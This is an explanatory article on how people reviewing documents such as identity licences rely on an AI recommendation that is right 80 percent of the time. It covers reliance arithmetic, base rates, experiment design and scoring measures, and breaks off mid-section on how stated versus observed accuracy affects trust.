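# Human review of documents with an AI recommendation that is right 80 percent of the time

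## What it means for a recommendation to be right 80 percent of the time

Many organisations that check documents can pair an AI system, which proposes a verdict (the recommendation), with a person who makes the decision (the reviewer). At a bank that opens accounts online, for instance, software examines a photograph of a driving licence and recommends "valid" or "defective". An employee sees both the photograph and the recommendation, then decides. Court clerks can handle filings in the same way, and benefits officers can handle application forms. A defective document is one that ought to fail, whether because someone forged it, altered it or left out something the rules require.

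The usual reason for having a person review the AI's recommendations is that the person can catch its mistakes. If that works, the two together are right more often than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. But this is far from guaranteed. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites many experiments in which people with AI advice did worse than the AI would have done by itself. Simple arithmetic explains much of how that happens.

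A system that is right 80 percent of the time gives the correct verdict on four in five documents when tested on a large set whose true status is already known. Its chance of being right about a particular licence may be higher or lower. For example, the system could be right about nearly all sharp scans but only half of blurred ones, and still average 80 percent.

### Four outcomes and a formula

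Each recommendation is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it, so every decision falls into one of four cells.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Right decision | Wrong decision (under-reliance) |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Wrong decision (over-reliance) | Right decision |

Over-reliance means accepting a recommendation that is wrong. A reviewer over-relies by passing a forged licence that the AI called valid, or by turning away a customer whose genuine licence the AI called defective. Under-reliance means rejecting a recommendation that is right, which can also lead a reviewer to pass a forged licence or reject a genuine one. Appropriate reliance means accepting each recommendation that is right and rejecting each one that is wrong.

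A reviewer who accepts a recommendation might have given the same verdict without it. Some researchers therefore count only the cases where the person first disagreed with the AI, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used the plain four-cell definition and ten took the person's own first answer into account. The plain definition is enough to work out how often the final decision is right.

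Let *a* be the share of right recommendations that the reviewer accepts, and *b* the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects. With an AI that is right on 80 percent of documents,

team accuracy = 0.8*a* + 0.2*b*

where team accuracy is how often the final decision is right. The first term counts right advice that the reviewer kept, and the second counts wrong advice that the reviewer overturned. The second term depends on there being only two possible verdicts, because then rejecting a wrong one automatically lands on the right one. If a clerk had to pick one of thirty form types, rejecting a wrong suggestion would still leave 29 to choose from.

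A reviewer who accepts 90 percent of the right recommendations and rejects half of the wrong ones is correct 82 percent of the time (0.72 + 0.10), slightly more often than the AI. The gain is small because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones four to one, so rejecting a given share of the right ones loses four times as many correct decisions as rejecting the same share of the wrong ones gains. To beat 80 percent, *b*, the share of wrong recommendations rejected, must exceed 4 × (1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of right ones accepted. A reviewer who rejects 10 percent of the right recommendations must reject more than 40 percent of the wrong ones to do better than the AI, and one who rejects 25 percent of the right ones cannot do better, even by rejecting every wrong one.

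People in experiments can fall well short of this. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the results of an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the AI was right about 67 percent of the time. Based on that breakdown, participants in one condition accepted about 85 percent of the right recommendations and rejected about 13 percent of the wrong ones. Because they rejected so many right recommendations, they needed to reject about 31 percent of the wrong ones to match the AI's accuracy. Their accuracy was 61.5 percent, about six points below the AI's.

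### Following everything, and following 80 percent

A reviewer who accepts every recommendation has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and so is right 80 percent of the time. This looks like neglecting the job, and many people would feel more responsible rejecting about one recommendation in five, because they know that one in five is wrong.

If a reviewer rejects one in five recommendations to allow for the AI's errors but can't tell which ones are wrong, they will accept 80 percent of the right recommendations and reject 20 percent of the wrong ones. Team accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is twelve percentage points lower than if the reviewer had accepted every recommendation.

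Schoeffer and colleagues show that reviewers who cannot tell right advice from wrong are more accurate the more advice they accept. When the AI is right 80 percent of the time, each additional ten percentage points of acceptance raises their accuracy by six points. The table shows the results for 100 documents.

| Recommendations accepted, at random | Right decisions | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
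|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 80 | 68 | 16 | 16 |
| 90 | 74 | 18 | 8 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Psychologists call the habit of accepting recommendations in proportion to their accuracy "probability matching". Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, and about 10 percent responded to all of them or to none. The study is an imperfect test of document review because a student who ignored an alarm could get on with the other task, whereas a reviewer gains nothing by rejecting a recommendation. People also don't always match. A later article on humans and other primates states its conclusion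 in its title: *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*. But the temptation to match is easy to understand, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 80 percent of the recommendations. A reviewer who accepts 80 percent without being able to tell which are right would, on average, be correct 68 percent of the time.

### When always following is the best policy

Accepting every recommendation is best when three conditions all hold. First, the reviewer cannot check the recommendation against other evidence, or checking is not worth the effort. Second, the reviewer knows nothing about the individual case that would make one recommendation more doubtful than another. Third, the reviewer would be right less than 80 percent of the time without the AI.

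If a reviewer is right on 70 documents in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the two will disagree on 38 documents. The AI will be right on 24 of those and the reviewer on 14. So when this reviewer thinks a licence is forged and the AI's verdict is "valid", they have more reason to doubt their own view than to overrule the AI. The reviewer would be right on 80 percent of documents by always siding with the AI, 70 percent by always keeping their own view, and 75 percent by tossing a coin whenever the two disagree. The assumption of unrelated mistakes affects only how often they disagree. However much their mistakes overlap, the AI is right in ten more of the disagreements per hundred documents than the reviewer, because it is right on ten more documents overall.

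*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013), which dates from the late 1980s despite its later online date, imagines a decision aid that is right 70 percent of the time and a user who is right 60 percent of the time alone. The user considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it. On the rest, the user is right only 40 percent of the time, having used up time in deliberating. The overall result is 55 percent, which is worse than either the aid or the user alone. The paper concludes that someone who cannot distinguish good advice from bad should either routinely accept it or routinely ignore it. The choice depends on whether the aid or the user is better at the task. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) applies the same rule to alarm systems. A user should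 rely on an imperfect system if it discriminates better than they do, and work manually if it discriminates worse.

Guo and colleagues use the rule as a benchmark for human-AI teams. Their baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the human, and a team achieves complementarity only by exceeding it. They applied this to an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, a task similar to document review. Participants performed worse than the baseline in every condition with AI advice. Even an ideal decision-maker, who combined the human's and the AI's answers as well as possible, would have improved on the baseline only marginally, because the AI was so much better than the people that they had little to add.

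Lehner and colleagues anticipated the objection that people accept good advice more often than bad. They thought nobody should assume this without strong reasons, because it implies that the weaker problem-solver can outperform the stronger one before doing any independent work. This seems too pessimistic as a general claim, since recognising a wrong answer is sometimes much easier than producing a right one. For example, a clerk who could not have drafted a legal argument can still look up whether a cited case exists. But looking up the case is a form of checking, and the always-follow rule applies only where checking is unavailable or impractical.

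A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve on its results, even without checking its recommendations, by knowing where it is weak. Suppose a quarter of the documents are blurred scans and the rest are sharp. The AI is right on 90 percent of the sharp scans and 50 percent of the blurred ones, which averages to 80 percent. The reviewer is right on 70 percent of both. If the reviewer follows the AI on sharp scans and their own judgement on blurred ones, they are right 85 percent of the time. If they instead use their own judgement on a random quarter of the documents, they are right 77.5 percent of the time.

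A little skill at telling good advice from bad may not be enough to beat accepting all of it. In an example from Lehner and colleagues, a user who accepts 70 percent of the good advice and 30 percent of the bad is right 66 percent of the time. That is better than the 60 percent the user would get alone, but worse than the 70 percent they would get by accepting everything. A user who can correctly predict 70 percent of the time whether they would solve a problem themselves, and who uses the aid only when they expect to fail, is right about 74 percent of the time.

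### What an acceptance rate leaves open

Discrimination is a reviewer's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. It is separate from the reviewer's general readiness to accept recommendations. The acceptance rate, the share of all recommendations the reviewer accepts, measures only this readiness.

Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 documents, and a reviewer accepts 80 of its recommendations and rejects 20. If the reviewer rejects the 20 wrong recommendations, every decision is right. If the reviewer rejects 20 right ones instead, all 20 wrong ones are accepted and only 60 decisions are right. Each rejection moved from a right recommendation to a wrong one adds two right decisions, so team accuracy can range from 60 to 100 percent with the acceptance rate fixed at 80 percent. Random rejection catches four of the 20 wrong recommendations, which gives the 68 percent accuracy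 from before. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) had earlier worked out the same kind of range for an AI that is right two times in three. If a reviewer accepts two-thirds of its recommendations, accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 percent.

A team's accuracy doesn't determine its acceptance rate either. A team that is right 80 percent of the time might have accepted every recommendation, or it might have accepted 60 in 100, all of them correct, and rejected the other 40, half of which were also correct. No reviewer, however skilled, can match the AI's accuracy while accepting fewer than 60 percent of its recommendations, because they would have to reject more correct recommendations than incorrect ones.

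For this reason Schoeffer and colleagues insist on separating reliance, which is what the reviewer does with recommendations, from decision quality, which is how good the resulting decisions are. If a bank adds explanations to its licence-checking software and team accuracy rises from 62 to 77 percent, the reviewers could simply have gone from accepting a random 70 percent of recommendations to accepting a random 95 percent. The gain alone therefore doesn't show that the explanations help reviewers spot the AI's errors. Accepting every recommendation without review would raise accuracy further, to 80 percent.

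In a small sample, a reviewer can also appear to improve on the AI by luck. If the AI is right on eight documents out of ten and the reviewer rejects one recommendation at random, there is a one-in-five chance that the rejected recommendation was wrong, which would give the reviewer a score of nine out of ten.

### Whether accepting wrong advice is a mistake

If over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, a reviewer who accepts every recommendation will over-rely on 20 documents in every 100, even with good reason to accept them all. This doesn't quite fit the usual meaning of "over-rely", which implies a fault.

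*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging reliance on AI advice by how the case turned out. Its example is two loan applications with identical details and AI advice, where one borrower later repays and the other defaults. Under the outcome-based definition, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart at the time. Fok and Weld prefer what they call strategy-graded reliance, under which following the AI is appropriate whenever one should expect it to do better than the human, whatever happens afterwards.

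That example involves a prediction about the future. The outcome-based definition fits document review better, because a licence is already forged or genuine when the reviewer looks at it, and evidence that would settle the matter often exists. But the objection still applies if the reviewer can't get that evidence, because a forged licence and a genuine one can look identical on the screen.

Guo and colleagues make a related complaint about how researchers diagnose poor team performance. When a team does worse than the AI alone, people seem to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers who sort the mistakes into the four cells often find that most come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people relied on it too much. The table of random acceptance shows how both can be true. The reviewer who accepts 90 recommendations at random makes 18 errors of over-reliance and only 8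 of under-reliance. Rejecting more recommendations at random would make the reviewer's results worse, even though those counts seem to call for more scepticism. The reviewer would do better by either accepting all the recommendations or learning to tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

To address this, they split the shortfall from the best achievable result into loss from accepting AI recommendations too often or too rarely, and loss from accepting the wrong ones, which they call discrimination loss. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used law-school admission questions, participants accepted AI advice more often than was ideal, but nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so correcting the rate alone would have gained them very little.

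A word for accepting a wrong recommendation is still useful, because that is how a forged licence that the AI labelled valid gets approved. But the number of such cases doesn't establish that the reviewer behaved unreasonably.

### One accuracy figure, two error rates

The AI's verdicts of "valid" and "defective" usually don't deserve equal confidence, even though the 80 percent figure covers both. The reason is the base rate, the share of documents in the pile that are defective.

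If an AI reviews 1,000 documents, 100 of them defective, and is right on 80 percent of both the defective and the valid ones, it flags 80 of the defective documents and misses 20. It passes 720 of the 900 valid documents and wrongly flags the other 180.

| | Actually defective | Actually valid | Total | Share of these verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI says "defective"** | 80 | 180 | 260 | 31 percent |
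| **AI says "valid"** | 20 | 720 | 740 | 97 percent |

A verdict of "valid" is therefore almost always right, but a verdict of "defective" is wrong more than two times in three. This is because valid documents are so common in the pile that the 20 percent the AI wrongly flags outnumber the defective documents it flags. If half the pile were defective, the AI would flag 400 defective documents and 100 valid ones, and both verdicts would be right 80 percent of the time.

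People tend not to make this adjustment. Sherry's *Bayes's Theorem and Reliability* describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which 15 percent of a city's cabs are blue and the rest are green. A witness who identifies cab colours correctly 80 percent of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. Most people put the chance that it was blue at around 80 percent, but the same calculation as for the documents gives 41 percent.

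The positive predictive value is the share of "defective" verdicts that are right, and the negative predictive value is the share of "valid" verdicts that are right. Wiczorek and Meyer kept the two equal in their alarm experiment by making exactly half of the items faulty. Outside the laboratory, the conditions that warning systems look for tend to be rare, and Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observe in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors often have a low positive predictive value.

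An overall accuracy figure can also hide how the errors divide between defective and valid documents. In the pile with 100 defective documents, an AI would be 80 percent accurate if it caught all 100 and wrongly flagged 200 valid ones, or if it caught none and wrongly flagged 100 valid ones. Testing bodies for identity documents therefore report two numbers. FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2024), an industry association's standard, measures a false reject rate on genuine documents and a false accept rate on fraudulent ones. A system can do well on one measure but not the other. In a US government test of seven document-checking systems, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, one system met the target for false acceptances and a different one met the target for false rejections.

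Test sets also tend to contain a much higher share of forgeries than a bank is likely to see. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that an earlier test in the same government programme used 1,000 genuine cards and 1,000 fakes. A system that was right on 80 percent of each kind would be 80 percent accurate on that test, and 80 percent of the cards it flagged as fake would be fake. At a counter where one licence in a hundred is fake, the same system would still be 80 percent accurate, but only about 4 percent of the licences it flagged would be fake.

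The value of always following the AI also depends on the base rate. In the pile with 100 defective documents, a reviewer who ignored the AI and passed everything would be right 90 percent of the time, ten points better than the AI. A reviewer who knows that defects are rare therefore doesn't meet the condition of being less than 80 percent accurate unaided. But passing everything catches no forgeries, and 90 percent is a good score only if a missed forgery matters no more than a wrongly refused customer. Acting on all 260 flags stops 80 defective documents but refuses 180 valid ones. That is worth doing if letting a defective document through is more than 2.25 times as bad as refusing a valid one, which may well be true for forged identity documents. If the reviewer can check documents, the flagged ones are the place to start, because settling all 260 correctly would leave only the 20 missed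 defects and bring team accuracy to 98 percent.

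## How experiments with a deliberately imperfect AI are built and scored

Reviewers can over-rely on a recommendation only when it is wrong, which is rare if the system is accurate. If a system is right on 98 percent of documents and each participant reviews 16, about 72 percent of participants will never see a wrong recommendation. At 80 percent accuracy, the average participant sees about three wrong recommendations, and might have misjudged some of those documents without any advice. Researchers studying over-reliance therefore decide in advance how many recommendations will be wrong, and often which ones.

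### Where the errors come from

One method is to run a real model on items whose true status is known, then show participants a selection with extra mistakes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used a classifier that labelled hotel reviews as genuine or deceptive and was right 86 percent of the time. They picked 16 reviews, eight of which the classifier had mislabelled, so participants saw advice that was right half the time. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, fixed the accuracy of advice about used-car prices at exactly 75 percent in the same way. The main advantage of this method is that the mistakes are ones a real system makes. The drawback is that researchers can only use the mistakes they find, and the items a model gets wrong are likely to be more unusual than most.

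Researchers can also make up the recommendations, including the mistakes. In human-computer interaction this is known as the Wizard of Oz method, and Raees and Papangelis found simulated AI in seven of their 22 studies. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how researchers design these experiments, notes that simulation saves building a model and lets researchers set the accuracy, type of error and style of explanation exactly. But real models behave in complicated ways, and a poor imitation can make the results misleading. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had to generate plausible wrong answers because their model made no errors on the articles they chose.

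Experiments can also use questions that are hard for the model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, and the model was right on only 46 of them. This caseload is realistic for the systems the paper studies, which pass their doubtful cases to a person, but it would be a poor guide to an office where the reviewer sees every document.

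The AI's target accuracy also matters. Guo and colleagues judged Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment poorly suited to studying complementarity because the AI was much more accurate than the people. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the AI's accuracy close to that of the people, which gives each room to correct the other's mistakes. However, an organisation may well be buying a system because it is more accurate than its staff.

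### Which cases carry them

Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern a person can recognise, from random errors, which don't. A system that fails on blurred scans makes systematic errors. If all the errors are random and reviewers have no other evidence, they can't tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, so an experiment can't measure how well they do this. The researchers therefore concentrate on tasks where many of the errors are systematic.

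They also balanced the errors across the two verdicts. Of their 16 reviews, eight were deceptive, of which the classifier caught four and missed four, and eight were genuine, of which it passed four and wrongly flagged four. "Deceptive" and "genuine" verdicts were therefore equally likely to be right. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it removes a clue that reviewers have in practice, where defects are rare and "defective" verdicts are therefore more doubtful.

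Errors on one kind of item can also change how people treat another kind. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 people played farmers who predicted the water needs of two fictional crops. For each crop, they could make the prediction themselves or leave it to an AI. They had a simple rule for one crop and had to work out the other, harder one from experience. When the AI made systematic errors on the harder crop, people left the easier crop to it less often, even though its predictions there were still the best possible. Systematic errors on the easier crop could make people more willing to leave the harder one to the AI. There was also moderate evidence that people left the harder crop to the AI more often when its errors were small and constant than when they were rare and large.

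Deciding whether to hand a forecast to an algorithm is quite different from judging an AI recommendation about a licence on the screen. But if an experimenter puts all the AI's mistakes among the blurred scans, those mistakes may still affect how participants treat its recommendations on the sharp ones.

### Whether the reviewer answers first

In a sequential design, participants give their own answer, see the recommendation and then decide whether to change their mind. In a concurrent design, they see the document and the recommendation together. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential design and 4 used a concurrent one; some used both.

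The sequential design shows directly what the advice changed. If a reviewer who thought a licence was genuine switches to "defective" after seeing the AI's verdict, the advice is the obvious explanation. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer the concurrent design because many real workflows don't ask for an independent answer first, and because people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. Lai and colleagues note that answering first makes people engage more deliberately with the decision. The sequential design may therefore reduce the reliance it is meant to measure.

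Fogliato and colleagues compared the two designs in an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy or error rates. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and thought that conclusion should be re-examined, because the best achievable result also differed between the two groups.

Researchers can estimate how often people accept advice without asking anyone to answer twice. For one of its analyses, *Beyond AI advice* compares people who saw the AI's advice with a separate group who did not. Suppose 40 percent of unaided reviewers disagree with the AI about a licence, but only 25 percent of advised reviewers do. The advice has reduced disagreement by 15 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the acceptance rate is 37.5 percent. This method doesn't change the normal workflow, but because it compares groups, it can't identify which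 reviewers changed their minds. The paper also scores acceptance as zero for any case on which everyone in the unaided group agreed with the AI, which lowers the average even though nobody rejected the advice.

### Feedback, pay and an unaided group

Schemmer and colleagues told participants whether they were right on two practice reviews, but not on the 16 that counted, and gave no figure for the AI's accuracy. Without feedback, participants have less reason to change their behaviour halfway through, so the researchers can treat all 16 decisions as roughly alike. The lack of feedback also resembles much document review, where an employee who passes a convincing forgery may never hear about it. Other experiments that Lai and colleagues surveyed do give feedback, which suits studies of whether people learn where the system fails.

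Experiments usually use pay to replace the real reasons a reviewer would have to care about the answer. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies that recruited crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Of the 88 that described their pay, 47 offered both a base payment and a bonus. Schemmer and colleagues paid €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct decision, so a participant who went from eight right answers to twelve earned an extra 48 cents. That gives people some reason to try, though perhaps not enough to spend several more minutes on a difficult review. Flat pay, as in the used-car experiment, gives them no financial reason to try. A bonus for each correct answer also makes every mistake cost the same amount, which is rarely true at a bank.

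Finding out whether the AI's advice helped requires an estimate of how accurate people are without it. A sequential design provides an imperfect estimate, since participants first answer without seeing the advice. A concurrent design needs a separate unaided group, which requires more money and participants. The used-car experiment had no such group, which is defensible if the aim is only to compare two ways of presenting the same advice, but leaves open whether the advice helped.

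*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* included an unaided group, whose results show that the model's advice was much less harmful than a count of the wrong answers people accepted would suggest. On the 46 questions the model got right, unaided people were correct 43.5 percent of the time, and people who saw the model's top two answers were correct 60.9 percent of the time. On the questions it got wrong, seeing its answers made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. The paper calls this over-reliance because participants adopted the wrong answers more often than not. But they were no less accurate on those questions than the unaided group, so many of them would probably have been wrong anyway.

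### Scoring two reviewers

Suppose reviewers A and B each judge the same 100 documents, see the AI's recommendations, and then make their final decisions. As in the earlier example, the AI is right on 80 documents and each reviewer is initially right on 70. The reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, so each reviewer disagrees with the AI on 38 documents. Neither reviewer changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

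| First answer and recommendation | Documents | Recommendations A accepts | Recommendations B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Reviewer wrong, AI right | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| Reviewer right, AI wrong | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **100** | **78** | **78** |

Both reviewers accept 78 percent of the recommendations, but A makes 74 right decisions and B makes 82. Splitting the acceptance rate by whether the recommendation was right helps show how they differ. A accepts 66 of the 80 right recommendations (82.5 percent) and 12 of the 20 wrong ones (60 percent). B accepts 70 of the right ones (87.5 percent) and 8 of the wrong ones (40 percent). The two rates need to be read together, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same point, that tests of how well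 people work with AI have to measure both catching errors and leaving correct output alone.

Of the 66 right recommendations that A accepted, A had already reached the same verdict on 56. Schemmer and colleagues count only the disagreements, and define two measures on them:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by following right advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

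relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Relative AI reliance is 42 percent (10/24) for A and 58 percent (14/24) for B. Relative self-reliance is 57 percent (8/14) for A and 86 percent (12/14) for B.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance add up to 100 percent if a person can't tell good advice from bad, however often they switch to the AI's answer. For example, someone who switches in a random 30 percent of disagreements will have a relative AI reliance of 30 percent and a relative self-reliance of 70 percent. A's two scores add up to 99 percent and B's to 144 percent.

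This casts doubt on one of Schemmer and colleagues' conclusions. Participants who saw recommendations without explanations had a relative AI reliance of 29.59 percent and a relative self-reliance of 71.87 percent. They take the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. But the two figures add up to about 101 percent. Participants switched in roughly 30 percent of cases when the advice was right and 28 percent when it was wrong, which looks like a general reluctance to switch and almost no ability to tell right advice from wrong. With explanations that highlighted influential words, the figures were 38.87 and 69.45 percent, so those participants do seem to have had a little of this ability.

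Reporting both measures also helps researchers avoid mistaking explanations that persuade people for ones that help them judge the AI's advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only highlighted features. But they also lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, which a study reporting only relative AI reliance would have missed.

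Over-reliance rates from different studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering quiz-style questions with AI help, reports over-reliance of only 1.7 percent, but it divides the cases where the AI misled people by all the cases where they were initially right, including those where the AI was right too. Reviewer A was misled on 6 documents, which can correctly be reported as 43 percent of the 14 where A was initially right and the AI was wrong, or as under 9 percent of all 70 where A was initially right.

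Measures based on disagreements also leave out most of the data. In the table, only 14 of 100 documents give any information about relative self-reliance. A session of 16 documents would yield about two per person, which helps explain why Schemmer and colleagues sampled documents so that their classifier was right on 50 percent of them. One exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had 206 disagreements from 27 participants, an average of fewer than eight each, including cases of both right and wrong advice.

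Schemmer and colleagues' measure also excludes the six documents on which the reviewer and the AI were both wrong, because it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. The plain four-cell definition counts these documents as over-reliance. Excluding them is reasonable for a measure of influence, but for a bank they may be the worst cases, since the forgery has passed two checks. A reviewer who takes a second look and catches one gets no credit for it.

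### Separating the two kinds of loss

Guo and colleagues start from the same disagreements but ask how much better the decisions could have been. Their measure of reliance is

reliance level = disagreements in which the reviewer sides with the AI ÷ all disagreements

A and B both have a reliance level of 16/38, or 42 percent. Whether that is too low depends on what information the reviewers had. Suppose the AI is right on 21 of the 24 disagreements that involve sharp scans, and the reviewer is right on 11 of the 14 that involve blurred scans. A rational reviewer who could see only whether a scan was blurred would side with the AI on every sharp scan and with themselves on every blurred one. They would get 32 of the disagreements right, and 88 documents overall, counting the 56 that the reviewer and the AI both got right. The best reliance level is therefore 24/38, or 63 percent, so both A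 and B under-rely on the AI.

If the same rational reviewer had to side with the AI only 16 times, as A and B did, they would choose 16 of the sharp scans. They would expect 14 right decisions on those, one on the remaining eight sharp scans and 11 on the blurred ones, for a total of 82. Guo and colleagues use this intermediate figure to divide the shortfall:

reliance loss = (best achievable result − best result at the actual reliance level) ÷ value of combining

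discrimination loss = (best result at the actual reliance level − actual result) ÷ value of combining

The value of combining is the best achievable result minus the result of the better fixed policy, which here is 88 − 80 = 8. Both reviewers have a reliance loss of 6/8, or 0.75. A also has a discrimination loss of 8/8, or 1, and B has none. B knows which scans to trust the AI on and should trust it more often. A would gain something from siding with the AI more often, but would gain at least as much from noticing the blur.

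Guo and colleagues state all this in terms of payoffs, and accuracy is the special case where every mistake counts equally. A bank could give missed forgeries more weight, which would change the best level of reliance on the AI. Measures based only on acceptance rates can't account for such weights.

The weak point of this method is that researchers have to estimate the best achievable result. Categories such as "blurred" and "sharp" are easy to count, but no two hotel reviews are alike. If each document is treated as its own category, the calculation derives the right choice for each one from the experiment's own results, as though a rational reviewer could have known it. In the example, this would raise the best achievable result from 88 to 94, and reviewers would appear to have missed distinctions that nobody could have seen. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is an upper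 bound. They used it for their main results, then grouped similar cases to get a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusions.

### How far the results carry over

These experiments are better for comparing conditions than for predicting rates. If researchers randomly assign participants to see advice with or without explanations, and keep the AI, the pay and the documents the same for everyone, a reliable difference between the groups is probably due to the explanations. It is much riskier to assume that bank staff would give up a right answer for wrong advice in 28 percent of cases, as Schemmer and colleagues' participants did.

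The most obvious difference from real use is that the AI errs more often in the experiments. Arithmetic can correct for some of this. Schemmer and colleagues' participants were right on 55.5 percent of reviews before the advice. If they had switched answers at the same rates with an AI that was right 80 percent of the time, they would have been right about 63 percent of the time, assuming that their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's and that they never changed an answer it agreed with. The same calculation for an AI that is right half the time gives 54 percent, which matches the experiment's result.

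But the correction assumes that people treat reliable and unreliable systems alike. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people soon over-relied on very reliable automation and under-relied on unreliable automation. If so, an experiment in which the AI makes many errors probably understates how often people would accept a wrong recommendation from a better system. Withholding feedback and accuracy figures reduces the problem, because participants can then use only their own judgement to work out that the AI is often wrong.

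Errors in an experiment can also be more obvious than a real system's, particularly if someone made them up. Irons and colleagues edited their wrong answers to match the right ones in format and level of detail, so that participants couldn't spot them by appearance. This helps, but it doesn't show that a real system would make the same mistakes. Sampling errors from a real model is the stronger defence.

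People who notice an AI's error may become suspicious of its other recommendations. Erlei and colleagues cite studies in which people reacted more strongly to errors that came early. Shuffling the documents for each participant stops early errors from favouring one condition, but it doesn't make the experience realistic. A participant who sees a mistake on the second document has seen only one good recommendation before it, while an employee may have seen hundreds.

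Low stakes are ethically justified, because an experiment should not let a forger open an account, but they are harder to defend as realistic. Lai and colleagues warn that findings about reliance on low-risk tasks may not hold for high-risk ones. Kaur and colleagues add that participants may be motivated mainly by money instead of the importance of the decision. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth more to them. Since participants earn only a few cents for a right answer, these experiments probably overstate how often people accept the AI's recommendations.

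Twenty of the 22 studies in their review used lay people or crowd workers. This lets researchers recruit samples that average about 309 people, and small differences in reliance would be hard to detect with a dozen fraud examiners. Schemmer and colleagues also point out that online communities, not only professionals, often spot deceptive content. The case for using lay people is weaker for tasks that depend on training. According to Lai and colleagues, people in some studies were close to guessing when they tried to detect deceptive reviews. Such participants have little basis for overruling an AI, whereas a document examiner who knows how a genuine licence looks under magnification may have a good one.

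The choice of task adds to the problem because, as Lai and colleagues found, researchers often pick tasks for which a suitable dataset exists. One good reason the hotel reviews are popular is that the right answers are known, since crowd workers wrote the deceptive ones to order. But their popularity means that several well-known findings about reliance come from a task few people do for a living.

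Finally, the sessions are short, which keeps tiredness from affecting the comparison. Sixteen decisions are enough to see how people treat an unfamiliar system, but too few to show complacency, the gradual loss of attention that can follow a long run of good advice. A bank employee who has accepted several thousand correct recommendations may check the next licence far less carefully than someone who started using the system ten minutes ago. Lai and colleagues call for field studies and studies that follow people over time, and five years later Raees and Papangelis still describe how reliance develops as under-explored.

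## How reliance changes with the accuracy of the system

Reviewers can find out how accurate a system is either from a figure someone gives them or by seeing how its recommendations turn out. Without either, they have to guess, usually from a general idea of what AI can do. The stated, observed and expected figures can all differ. For example, a supplier might quote 95 percent for software that is right on 80 percent of the licences a bank receives, while the employee using it had expected about 60 percent.

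### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, separated a model's stated accuracy from the accuracy people observed. In their first experiment, 1,994 people read details of 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one of the pair would want to see the other again. For each date, they then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, and others were told it was 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent. Everyone saw the same predictions from the model. After 20 dates, a screen showed people their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80 percent.

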